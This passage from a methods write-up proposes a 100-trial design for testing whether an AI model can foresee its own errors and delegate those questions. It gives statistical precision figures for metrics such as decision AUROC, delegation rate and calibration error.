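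Using a more sophisticated measure of metacognition does not make up for having too few trials. Rahnev also used human data to test how well his 17 measures detect a small loss of self-knowledge. He altered 2% of trials, lowering confidence by one point on correct answers and raising it by one point on errors. On average, the measures fell by 0.35 of their standard deviation with 50 trials, 0.50 with 100 and 1.04 with 400. Sixteen of the measures had broadly similar precision, and the other was clearly worse.

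### A design for 100 trials

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model can predict which questions it will get wrong. The budget covers 100 questions with one delegation decision each, plus some cheaper baseline runs.

1. Find a question set on which the model gets between 30% and 70% right, and draw 100 questions at random. If there is no such set, select 50 right and 50 wrong questions from a larger pool.
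2. Use no more than one question from each template or source text. In Qiu's tests with school mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each had its own template and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates.
3. Run the baseline three to five times with differently worded prompts, label each question by the majority result, and keep the questions with inconsistent results. Ask for confidence in a separate prompt.
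4. Set t to the nearest convenient value to the baseline accuracy, and show the model a history with exactly that share of correct answers.
5. Choose the primary metric and any equivalence margin before running the game.

The AUROC of the decisions is the best primary metric because it directly measures whether the model delegates the right questions. The half-widths below assume the same proportions as in the shared example, t = 0.5, and an AUROC of 0.70 for stated confidence.

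| Metric | Role | Half-width with 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the decisions | Primary | 0.09 |
| Share of right trials answered, share of wrong trials delegated | Report with the primary metric | 0.13 each |
| Delegation rate | Descriptive | 0.09 |
| Hindsight regret, crediting t | Descriptive | 0.05 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | Descriptive | 0.10 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | Descriptive | 0.10 |
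| Accuracy when answering | Descriptive, next to baseline accuracy | 0.12 |
| ECE | Omit | A calibrated model could score 0.10 |
| Regret against the better fixed policy | Omit | The reference is about 0.02 too high |

This design has an 83% chance of producing an interval entirely above 0.5 if the true decision AUROC is 0.64, but only a 13% chance if it is 0.54. The design is also too small to establish that self-knowledge is negligible. If the true AUROC is exactly 0.5, about 860 trials are needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin of ±0.05.

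An evaluator deciding whether to deploy a model with a particular human teammate should instead use the team's gain over always answering and over always delegating as the primary metric. They should draw the 100 questions from the real workload without balancing them, and collect the teammate's answers to all of them. If the model and the teammate are each right about half the time, the confidence intervals for the two gains would have half-widths of about 8 and 11 points, respectively.
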